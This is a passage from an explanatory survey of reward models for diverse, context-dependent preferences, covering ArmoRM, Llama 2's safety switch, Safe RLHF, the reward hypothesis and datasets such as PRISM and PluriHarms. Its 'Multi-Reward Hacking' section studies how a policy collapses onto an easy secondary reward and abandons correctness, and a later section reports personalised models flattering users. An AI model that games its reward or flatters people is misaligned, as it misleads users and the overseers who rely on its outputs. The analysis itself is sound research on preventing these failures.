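Shen and colleagues warn about this risk in MiCRo, whose reward functions are learned without supervision. They suggest testing each function on safety datasets, switching off any that gives unusually high scores to answers people rejected as harmful, and having people inspect the answers each function scores highest. Both checks take little effort because the functions are separate and the router can be trained without the ones removed. But a safety dataset can reveal only the kinds of harm it contains, and if a function has learned a legitimate taste along with a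 harmful one, removing it takes away both.

The problem is worse under MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group. A group that wants harmful answers will usually be badly off under a safe policy, so the algorithm would train the policy to satisfy that group. Before using any such rule, someone has to decide which groups' preferences should count.

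## Scoring several objectives and weighting them by context

The reward functions in a learned mixture have no names, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one favours. A multi-objective reward model starts with named qualities, such as helpfulness and safety. It scores an answer on each, then combines the scores in a way that can depend on context. The example below uses invented scores for the two headache answers and changes only the weights.

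| | Helpfulness | Safety | Total, 30% helpfulness and 70% safety | Total, 90% helpfulness and 10% safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | **0.81** | 0.63 |
| Breezy answer | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.56 | **0.68** |

The two sets of weights rank the answers in opposite orders. A model can therefore reproduce a preference reversal without a separate reward function for each context, as long as it has the right weights for each one.

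### ArmoRM: nineteen scores and a router

The best-known model of this kind is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues presented in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). They wanted to use the detail that is lost when developers convert the ratings in many datasets into comparisons. After conversion, a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3.

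ArmoRM learns directly from ratings. Wang and colleagues took an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze it, and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 kinds of rating from the model's internal features. Five kinds cover general qualities such as correctness and verbosity, five cover qualities such as truthfulness and honesty, five concern code, one records whether an answer is safe, and three are overall grades. They took the ratings from eight datasets and rescaled them all to run from 0 to 1.

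Some of the 19 objectives overlap. Helpfulness appears twice because 200 human annotators in the United States rated it in one dataset and GPT-4 rated it in another, using different rules. Wang and colleagues kept the two sets of ratings separate, so each score reflects who did the rating as well as the quality being rated.

Most of the scores also rose with length. The router can't fix this, because its weights are never negative and so it can't subtract one score from another. Wang and colleagues instead corrected each score before combining them:

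$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Because this removes the link only on average, padding may still raise an answer's score on some kinds of prompt, and a long answer may be marked down even when the reader needs the length.

The router is a small network that reads the prompt and produces 19 weights that add up to 1. The final reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores. Wang and colleagues froze everything else and trained the router on roughly a million comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. The router weights scores whose meanings were defined beforehand, unlike a router over learned groups, so a developer can see which qualities produced a high total.

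The router doesn't take the answer as input, so all answers to a prompt get the same weights, and a policy can't get more favourable weights by changing its answer. The router can learn to put more weight on correctness for medical prompts, but a clinician and a layperson who type the same question get the same weights.

### A good score on a benchmark that has been replaced

In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The model it was built on scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM's largest gains over its base model were on difficult chat prompts, from 65.1 to 76.8, and on reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3. The router's training data included 80,000 comparisons from a mathematics dataset, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning. Wang and colleagues didn't report a version with fixed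 weights, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the router.

RewardBench later became a poor guide to the strongest models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after RLHF. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. *Beyond Rubrics* reported results on both benchmarks in mid-2026.

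Models that give each answer a single score have since done very well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 84.1 on RewardBench 2 for a model of ArmoRM's size, and 86.5 for an experimental version trained on more data. On RM-Bench, which tests for bias towards style over substance, the two models scored 92.8 and 96.0, compared with 69.2 for ArmoRM. The Skywork models were trained on at least 26 million carefully filtered comparisons, which seems to have helped more than separate scores and a router did.

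These benchmarks don't show whether a router picks the right weights for a context, because a model could rank first on both while giving every reader the same answer. Nearly all their prompts have a fixed correct choice, and Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided safety questions on which users might disagree.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared ArmoRM with an earlier single-score Skywork model. For each of four qualities, including helpfulness and safety, Nadaf listed the ten internal components that contributed most to the score. In the Skywork model, the lists were nearly the same for every quality, with overlaps of 0.82 to 1.00. In ArmoRM, the overlaps were 0.43 to 0.67, so it seems to treat the qualities more separately. However, a component's apparent contribution poorly predicted the effect of altering it.

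Nadaf also found that, in both models, the internal directions for the four qualities pointed broadly the same way and none conflicted. If the qualities mostly rise and fall together, changing their weights will rarely change which answer scores highest.

### Llama 2's switch between helpfulness and safety

Meta trained two reward models for the chat version of Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (2023) argues that a single model would have a harder task, because it would have to distinguish hostile prompts from innocent ones as well as pick the better answer. Each model did best on test data for its own objective.

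Meta combined them with a switch instead of a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as risky, or } R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Meta had tagged the prompts in its training set that might lead to unsafe answers. The reward is the safety score for those prompts and for any answer whose safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise, it is the helpfulness score.

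The tag is context that someone supplied by hand, and the threshold is a fallback for prompts that nobody tagged. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it. If the rates are similar for untagged prompts, the helpfulness model alone would score nearly half of the unsafe answers to them.

The switch can also rank an answer it flags as unsafe above a safe one. Suppose an untagged prompt has one answer with a safety score of 0.14 and another that is safe but has a helpfulness score of 0.05. The first answer's reward is 0.14 and the second's is 0.05, so training favours the first.

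This happens because the rule compares score levels from two models, and comparisons between answers don't determine those levels. Meta checked the scores against human ratings on a seven-point scale and found they matched well overall. That supports each model's scale separately, but it doesn't show that 0.14 for safety is better than 0.05 for helpfulness.

### A compromise that no set of weights selects

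Weighted sums avoid this abrupt switch but have their own limitation. Suppose someone asks how to stop taking a prescribed sedative, which can be dangerous to do suddenly. One answer is a complete schedule for cutting the dose, written without knowing the patient. Another is a refusal that says only to see a doctor. A third explains why the dose has to come down slowly, which symptoms are urgent and what to ask the doctor. The scores for these answers are invented.

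| | Helpfulness | Safety | Total, 30% on helpfulness | Total, 50% | Total, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full schedule | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.37 | **0.55** | **0.73** |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | **0.73** | **0.55** | 0.37 |
| Explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The explanation never gets the highest total, whatever the weights. If helpfulness has weight $w$, the schedule scores $0.1 + 0.9w$ and the refusal scores $1 - 0.9w$. These average 0.55, so at least one of them is always 0.55 or more, while the explanation always scores 0.5. Yet neither of the other answers beats the explanation on both qualities, and many people would choose it.

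ArmoRM's router has the same problem. Its weights change from prompt to prompt but are fixed for any one prompt, and with these scores the explanation would lose under any weights the router could assign.

One can defend the weighted sum on averages, but the person asking gets only one answer. A policy that gave the schedule half the time and the refusal half the time would average 0.55 on both qualities, which is better than 0.5 on both, but each answer would be either risky or useless.

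The explanation does win if the designer instead picks the answer whose lower score is highest, or the most helpful answer with a safety score of at least 0.4. Both rules require meaningful score levels, which the weighted sum does not.

### Treating harm as a limit

*Safe RLHF* sets a limit on harm. Its crowdworkers compared answers for helpfulness and for harm, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A reward model learned helpfulness from the comparisons. A separate "cost model" learned harm from both the comparisons and the labels, and training pushed its scores above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. The labels were needed to set this zero point because comparisons only rank answers against each other.

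The original aim was to make answers as helpful as possible while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Since training can't readily guarantee that for every answer a model might write, the method uses an average instead:

$$\text{maximise average } R(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average } C(x,y) + d \le 0$$

Here $R$ is helpfulness, $C$ is the cost, and the designer uses $d$ to make the limit stricter or looser. Training maximises helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and $\lambda$ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it is within it. So at any moment the policy is maximising a weighted sum, but the designer doesn't have to guess the weight in advance. Human evaluators found that three rounds of training with this method made a 7-billion-parameter model both more helpful and less harmful.

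Setting a minimum for average safety, rather than for the safety of each answer, can change which policy is best. In the sedative example, suppose average safety has to be at least 0.5. A policy that gives the schedule five times out of nine and the refusal four times out of nine has an average safety of exactly 0.5 and an average helpfulness of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the explanation. A minimum of 0.5 for each answer would rule out the schedule and select the explanation.

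The multiplier also depends on the policy's average behaviour over all prompts, not on the current prompt. The cost model can score the same advice differently for different prompts, but the weight on harm relative to helpfulness is the same whether the user is a poet or works in a poisons unit.

### When the easier reward takes over

A combined score that ranks finished answers sensibly may still train a model to do the wrong thing. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one reward is easier to obtain than another. Their main examples pair a primary reward for correctness with a secondary reward, such as one for brevity.

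The mathematical model has three possible behaviours and two rewards, primary and secondary, each of which is either earned or not. The first behaviour earns neither reward. The second pursues the secondary reward, which it always earns, and also earns the primary reward with probability $\eta$. The third pursues the primary reward. It earns both rewards with probability $\eta$, and otherwise earns the primary reward alone with probability $\rho$, which is low when the task is hard.

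A symmetric rule treats the two rewards alike, as a plain average does. Li and colleagues show that pursuing the secondary reward then has the higher expected score, by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

where $f(1,0)$ is the combined score for earning one reward and $f(0,0)$ is the score for earning neither. The difference is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1. The reason is simple. Apart from the cases where both rewards come together, each behaviour is trying for one reward of equal value, and one of them sometimes fails.

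With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the primary behaviour gives a correct answer 91% of the time and the secondary one only 10%. Yet a plain average of the two rewards scores the secondary behaviour higher, at 0.55 against 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO, a common training algorithm, ends up producing only the secondary behaviour from any starting point. The proof assumes that a policy pursuing the secondary reward is certain to get it, which is nearly true for brevity.

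GRPO can cancel the effect of giving a secondary reward a smaller weight, because it samples a group of answers to each prompt and divides each answer's difference from the group's average reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose none of eight answers to a hard problem is correct and only one is short. The short answer is 2.65 standard deviations above the average whether the weight on brevity is 0.1 or 1, so the smaller weight has no effect on problems the model can't yet solve.

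Li and colleagues propose a gate that counts the secondary reward only after the policy has earned the primary one. In their experiments, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct but long answer ½, and a correct, short answer 1. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, where "short" means under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Pass@4 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

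| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Share of answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Average of correctness and brevity | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Lower of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

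When trained on the average of the two rewards, the model stopped solving problems and wrote a nine-token guess. Training with the gate kept most of the accuracy and shortened answers by 44% compared with training on correctness alone. Taking the lower of the two rewards did no better than averaging. It gives no reward for a short wrong answer, but also none for a long correct one, so the easiest way for the model to get any reward is to guess and occasionally be right. The same rule correctly favored the sedative explanation, so a rule that is good for choosing among finished answers can still be a poor training reward.

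With an adjustable multiplier on a constraint, similar to the one in *Safe RLHF*, the score also fell to 0.222. In one other test, which rewarded negative answers to mathematics problems, the weights of 90% and 10% worked for Qwen3-4B, which kept a pass@4 of 0.616, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040. Weights tuned on one model may therefore fail on another.

Someone has to choose which reward the gate treats as primary. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model least, on the theory that a reward with an easy shortcut moves the policy far from where it started. This method picked correctness in every test, but they acknowledge that a small change doesn't prove a reward is the one people care about. The method also assumes that exactly one reward deserves priority, and for an assistant, which reward that is could depend on context. Accuracy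 should probably come before warmth in a clinic, but it is much less clear that it should when someone's dog has died.

### Fixed preferences, changing importance

ArmoRM expresses context by changing the weights. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that a person's priorities often stay the same, while context changes how much a particular feature matters to them. For example, someone who always values safety over speed may let a kitchen robot pass right over the stove when it is off, but want the robot to keep further away as the stove heats up, because safety then requires more distance.

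They write the reward as a function of "calibrated features":

$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \phi_i'\big(\phi_i(s),\, s\big)$$

Here $s$ is the whole situation, $\phi_i$ is a plain feature such as distance from the stove, and $\phi_i'$ is that feature adjusted for context. The weights $\theta_i$ are the person's priorities and don't change. If the stove is cold, $\phi_i'$ should be the same at any distance, but if it is hot, $\phi_i'$ should rise steeply as the robot moves away.

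Algebraically, this is indistinguishable from changing the weights, because a feature that has become flat has the same effect as one with a weight of zero. The difference is that the robot can reuse what it learns for people with different priorities. Once it has learned that a cold stove makes distance irrelevant, it can apply that both to someone who cares mostly about speed and to someone who cares mostly about safety.

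To learn a calibrated feature, such as distance from the stove, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one it respects that feature better, or whether the two are equal. It then learns the person's priorities from ordinary comparisons, in which the person says which situation they prefer overall.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with simulated users in three settings, where a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. With only 5 to 10 ordinary comparisons, their method was up to 15% more accurate than methods that learn a shared representation from many tasks, and it could match their accuracy with a tenth as many comparisons. These figures exclude the 100 or 300 questions that each method had already used to learn its features. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features instead of one, because the method then had to divide its questions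 among them.

Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences. They judged the calibrated features to match those preferences better than the plain ones, with little further improvement after 50 questions per feature. But they disagreed about the effect context should have. Six wanted roughly the same relationship between a utensil's sharpness and its distance from a person, and the other six described five different variations. So the effect of context was partly personal too, and a robot couldn't simply apply what it learned about it from one user to the next.

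The approach also needs features that people can understand and a context that the robot can detect. The robot could detect heat from the stove because this was one of its inputs. Similarly, a chatbot could learn that a list of warning signs matters more at a clinic than between friends, while the value placed on the reader's health stays the same. This could greatly reduce the amount of data needed, but the model would still need input indicating that it was at a clinic.

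### Can one number express every goal?

All these methods end with a single quantity for training to maximise. Researchers have long disagreed about whether that is always possible. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver and colleagues went further and proposed that intelligence itself can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that intelligent agents need several explicit objectives, and that relying on one number makes unsafe behaviour more likely.

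In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified exactly which goals satisfy the hypothesis. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent those preferences if and only if five conditions hold.

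| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options have a ranking, which may be a tie | One that has no ranking between justice and mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C | Following the majority when its preferences form a cycle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | A limit on average harm |
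| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | A ban on even the smallest chance of harm |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | "Do something different in each of two rooms" |

The first four are the classic conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they guarantee a single utility number for each whole history. The fifth lets that number break down into rewards for separate steps:

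$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

where $t$ is a step, $h$ is the history that follows, and $\gamma(t)$ is the discount on whatever comes after. For a reward model that scores one complete answer, the first four conditions do nearly all the work.

The goal about two rooms comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which proved that there are tasks that no such step-by-step reward can express. Whether turning left in the second room is good depends on what the agent did in the first. Giving the agent a memory of the first room solves the problem, so this is a fairly mild objection to single rewards.

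Limits on an objective are a more serious problem for a single reward. In the sedative example, suppose average safety must be at least 0.5 and, subject to that, more helpfulness is better. The explanation meets the limit and the schedule doesn't, so the explanation is better. If each is mixed equally with the refusal, the explanation mixture averages 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.75 for safety, and the schedule mixture averages 0.55 for both. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the schedule mixture is now better. This reversal violates independence, which is one of Bowling and colleagues' necessary conditions, so no single reward has an expected value that ranks all these options correctly.

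Someone who accepts the conditions will object to limits on averages because, if the schedule is worse than the explanation, adding the same refusals to both shouldn't make the schedule the better choice. Someone who wants the limit will reply that risk to the public depends on totals and that independence is the wrong demand. The theorem shows what they disagree about but can't settle who is right. Completeness is also disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting goals that can't be compared or measured on one scale.

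The theorem also does not show that anyone can find the right reward. Even when a suitable one exists, keeping the scores separate until late in the process lets developers see which quality raised a total and change the weights without collecting new ratings. However, much of the trouble blamed on single rewards comes from combining scores too simply. The gate that Li and colleagues used is also a single number, and it worked where a simple average failed.

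Preferences that depend on context don't break any of the five conditions if the context is part of the history. Preferring the careful answer at a clinic and the breezy one from a friend is consistent, because each answer in each setting is a separate outcome. Bowling and colleagues also allow the designer who supplies the reward to observe more than the agent does, so a reward can in principle depend on a context the policy never sees. The policy would then be trained on the right scores, but it would still have to guess which context it was in.

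## What datasets of diverse preferences show

A reward model that uses context can beat a single reward only if people's disagreements are stable enough to learn and large enough to make a noticeable difference in the answers they get. Most early preference datasets couldn't be used to test either condition because they didn't record who made each choice, but several newer datasets do record this.

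### Recording who judged what

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced PRISM, the best-known dataset of diverse preferences. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, described themselves in a survey and wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant typed an opening prompt, saw up to four answers from different models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest. The dataset contains 68,371 ratings, about 46 per person, each linked to the participant's pseudonymous profile.

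Participants in PRISM chose their own topics, which makes the conversations fairly realistic. It also means that two people rarely judged the same answer, so the dataset can't easily show whether they would have disagreed about it.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and had the same 100 people rate the same 150 prompts. Participants scored how harmful each request was, from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a question about trafficking children). To find contested requests, the researchers had a DeepSeek model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. An algorithm then picked 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. Selecting prompts this way is good for studying disagreement but exaggerates how common it is. Participants also rated only the requests, not the answers that a reward model would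 score.

Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. This comparison slightly favours prompt features, because annotators' traits can't explain differences in ratings that all annotators share, such as rating child trafficking as more harmful than the weather. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Li and colleagues also found that fitting safety models to individuals' judgements improved predictions, although a lot of room for improvement remained.

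### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted 100 examples of annotator disagreement from each of two datasets by cause. One dataset was HelpSteer2, whose public version had left out the examples with the most disagreement. Annotators disagreed about formatting, answers that suited readers with different backgrounds and goals, and matters of taste. They also disagreed about whether the model should have refused and which of two refusals was better.

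Most of these causes involve context. A prompt or profile could include the reader's background and goals, and when to refuse depends partly on the standards of the setting. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation from random variation. But the same cause can produce both. If a medical question is ambiguous, clinicians may consistently read it one way and laypeople another, which a model can learn. Other annotators may just guess what it means, producing random disagreement that a model can't learn to predict.

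### Answers too alike to reveal a preference

A dataset can also hide disagreement if the candidate answers are too similar. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, an annotator who wants a religious reply has to choose on other grounds, and the dataset doesn't record that preference.

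Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often this happens. They surveyed nationally representative samples, totaling 15,000 people, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Three answers expressed different values, one at each extreme and one in between, and the fourth was a standard answer from Llama 3.3. The main analysis used two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression.

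Preferences varied widely in every country. The largest number of people were near the middle, so they didn't form two opposing camps, but many leaned clearly in each direction. The 21 language models in the study were much more uniform. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences.

When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking it for four answers that represented diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Standard training methods struggled to learn traditional preferences from PRISM's original answers, even though 21 models had written them, but did much better with the more varied sets from a single model.

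Zhang and colleagues used such varied sets to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so the dataset can show disagreement about the same item, which PRISM mostly can't. But because the answers were chosen for their variety, they will divide people more than those a chatbot would normally give.

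### Do people agree with themselves?

Asking the same person twice can show whether a disagreement reflects firm views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM and PluriHarms for cases where one person had scored two very similar items. They counted the scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

The paper reports that 19.9% of such pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, but also that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. The gap seems to arise mainly because the two figures come from different sets of pairs. An appendix repeats the PRISM count with a much larger set of pairs. Some gap would be normal even with the same pairs, because a pooled rate counts every pair equally and a median counts every annotator equally.

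| PRISM pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 | Number of pairs | At least 15 points apart | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| Appendix | 43,933 | 24,138 | 54.9% |

The appendix's 54.9% is close to the median of 56.4%. The appendix also cites an earlier calculation in which only about 27% of PRISM annotators had any inconsistency. If that figure refers to the 683 pairs, the median annotator in the main analysis had no inconsistency, so the 56.4% median can't have come from that analysis.

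The larger set probably consists mostly of different answers to the same prompt. The similarity measure compared prompts, and PRISM participants scored up to four answers to each opening prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations would give up to about 48,000 pairs. A person can score one answer 80 and another 40 without being inconsistent. The 19.9% is therefore the better estimate of how often people contradict themselves, but it may still be too high, since the two answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs.

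### Forty-four repeated cases

In 44 of those pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. The two scores differed by 35 points on average and by up to 90. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by their likely cause. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real preference, as with the greeting, and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion or carelessness, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. In the last case, the annotator seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

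The labels are judgement calls, and some of the scores may have another explanation. PRISM participants rated opening answers side by side, so a plain greeting might score 100 next to three poor replies and much less next to three charming ones. The 44 cases also don't give a rate, because the researchers examined only the inconsistent repeats. They contain little evidence about values, since eighteen were greetings and other social formulas, eight were factual questions, and only four involved contested values. People apparently repeat greetings to a chatbot more often than they repeat questions about contested topics such as abortion.

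PluriHarms provides better evidence on sensitive subjects, but only from seven pairs of similar prompts. An annotator's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of cases. That figure includes four pairs in which the researchers thought one prompt was worse. In about 106 of these 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator correctly gave the worse prompt a clearly higher harm rating.

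The three pairs that made the same request in different words are a fairer test. An annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. The results depended heavily on the subject. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, but in 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0. Such judgements would be poor training data for a personal reward model, at least without asking the annotator again.

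### Harm verdicts that changed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They compared five-person panels drawn from all annotators with panels drawn only from the more consistent half or only from the less consistent half. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

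In the appendix, using only the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11. These total 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to add the effects of two different filters.

This analysis also defined inconsistency differently, as how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with a random selection of that person's scores. By this measure, someone who gives a mild question about self-harm 10 and a request for methods 95 looks inconsistent, although the task requires telling the two apart, while someone who gives both 90 looks very consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" annotators' harm ratings were 13 points higher on average. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of judges matters in small panels, but not that the discarded judgements were unstable. Nobody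 has yet tested whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

### Stable wishes and noisy scores

A follow-up to PRISM found that preferences were much more stable. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the original participants back after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This probably overstates the stability, because people may be reluctant to reject their own words, and 47% made edits when they had the chance. But the edits were mostly small, even though the share of the group using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

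These results are compatible with the noisy scores. Someone can want a polite and truthful assistant for years and still score the same greeting very differently on two occasions, because that general wish doesn't determine the score.

A stable wish is useful for personalisation only if it is also distinctive. One PRISM participant asked for an AI that was kind, respectful and factual, and probably few people would object to that. In the study that introduced P-GenRM, Zhang and colleagues measured how much such statements help predict a sample of PRISM choices. OpenAI's o3 predicted 62.4% of the choices correctly with no information about the user, 63.3% with demographic details and 64.2% with the user's own statement. Adding an inferred persona and the user's ratings of which qualities mattered most raised this to 66.2%.

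*PRISM-X* also lets us estimate how consistent people are within one sitting. After talking to four models, participants ranked them and rated each out of 100. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Ignoring ties, the ratings and rankings agreed on about 79% of pairs. If both are equally noisy measures of the same preference, with independent errors, a model that captured that preference exactly would predict either one correctly for about 88% of pairs. Much of what people express is therefore stable enough to model, though no model could predict every choice.

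### A blind test on the people who supplied the data

Most tests of personalisation use simulated users. Kirk and colleagues instead tested personalised models on returning PRISM participants from 52 countries, whose own preferences had trained the models. Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which.

The first model was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers trained a second copy on everyone's PRISM choices together, and a third with P-RLHF, which also learns an embedding for each user. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the user in its instructions. For some participants the description gave only demographic details, and for others it included GPT-4o's summary of their past preferences.

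Participants held four rounds of conversations, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they typed a prompt, saw one answer from each of four models and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. They also said how much they would pay for a hypothetical weekly subscription to each.

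| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating compared with the ordinary model | Weekly price compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual preferences | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description of the user | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training accounted for three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Adding individual preferences raised the average rating by only another 1.46 points out of 100. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in first choices narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests, and the difference in final rankings was far from significant. Of the first choices that went to either trained model, about 53% went to the personalised one.

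Pooled training did well largely because people like many of the same things. Each additional 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57, and the trained models wrote longer answers. They also flattered users more, did more to build a relationship and gave more specific details, all of which were associated with higher ratings even after correcting for length. A single reward can easily learn such shared preferences. Satisfying some of them, particularly the one for flattery, may not be good for people in the long run, but a 52-minute experiment can't measure long-run effects.

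Participants also chose the answer that felt most personalised. In 79% of cases, this was also the answer they liked best, so feeling understood isn't reliable evidence that a model has learned anything about someone.

### What a gain of 1.46 points leaves open

The experiment is the best available evidence on what real people gain from personalisation, and it should lower expectations. But it tested only one method, P-RLHF, on one small model. P-RLHF trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model, so the result is weak evidence about how well a personal reward model could rank answers or train a larger policy.

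The pooled model also had some context, because prompts reveal a lot about the people who write them. Someone who asks for a prayer probably wants a religious answer. If participants returned to the topics they had discussed two years earlier, ordinary training on those old conversations could have adapted the pooled model to them without any user label. A single reward can therefore capture some differences between users, and the 1.46 points measure only what a user embedding adds to the prompt, not the total value of context.

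PRISM's answers may also have limited what the method could learn. They were short, because the researchers had asked the models to stay under 50 words. They also rarely expressed traditional values, so people who wanted answers that did had few chances to choose one. Each person gave only about 46 ratings, many of them noisy, which left little data for learning the embeddings.

The average gain of 1.46 points could also mean that a tenth of users gained 14.6 points and the rest gained nothing, which would matter much more than a gain of 1.46 points for everyone. Gains among people with unusual preferences would be the most interesting, because the pooled model is most likely to fail them. Giving some participants a model that used another person's embedding would also have been useful. If they had liked it as much as the model that used their own, the gain would have come from something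 other than knowledge of the individual.

The poor result for written descriptions also calls for caution, because those models gave the shortest answers, which accounts for much of the penalty, and stronger models would probably make better use of a description. Models given only demographic details received an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for those given a summary of past preferences and 65 for the model with a learned embedding. As in PluriHarms, demographic details were a weak guide to what someone wanted.

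All this concerns only one kind of context, the user's identity. *PRISM-X* didn't test whether a reward model should apply different standards in a clinic and among friends, or take an essay's purpose into account.

### Two benchmarks for personal preferences

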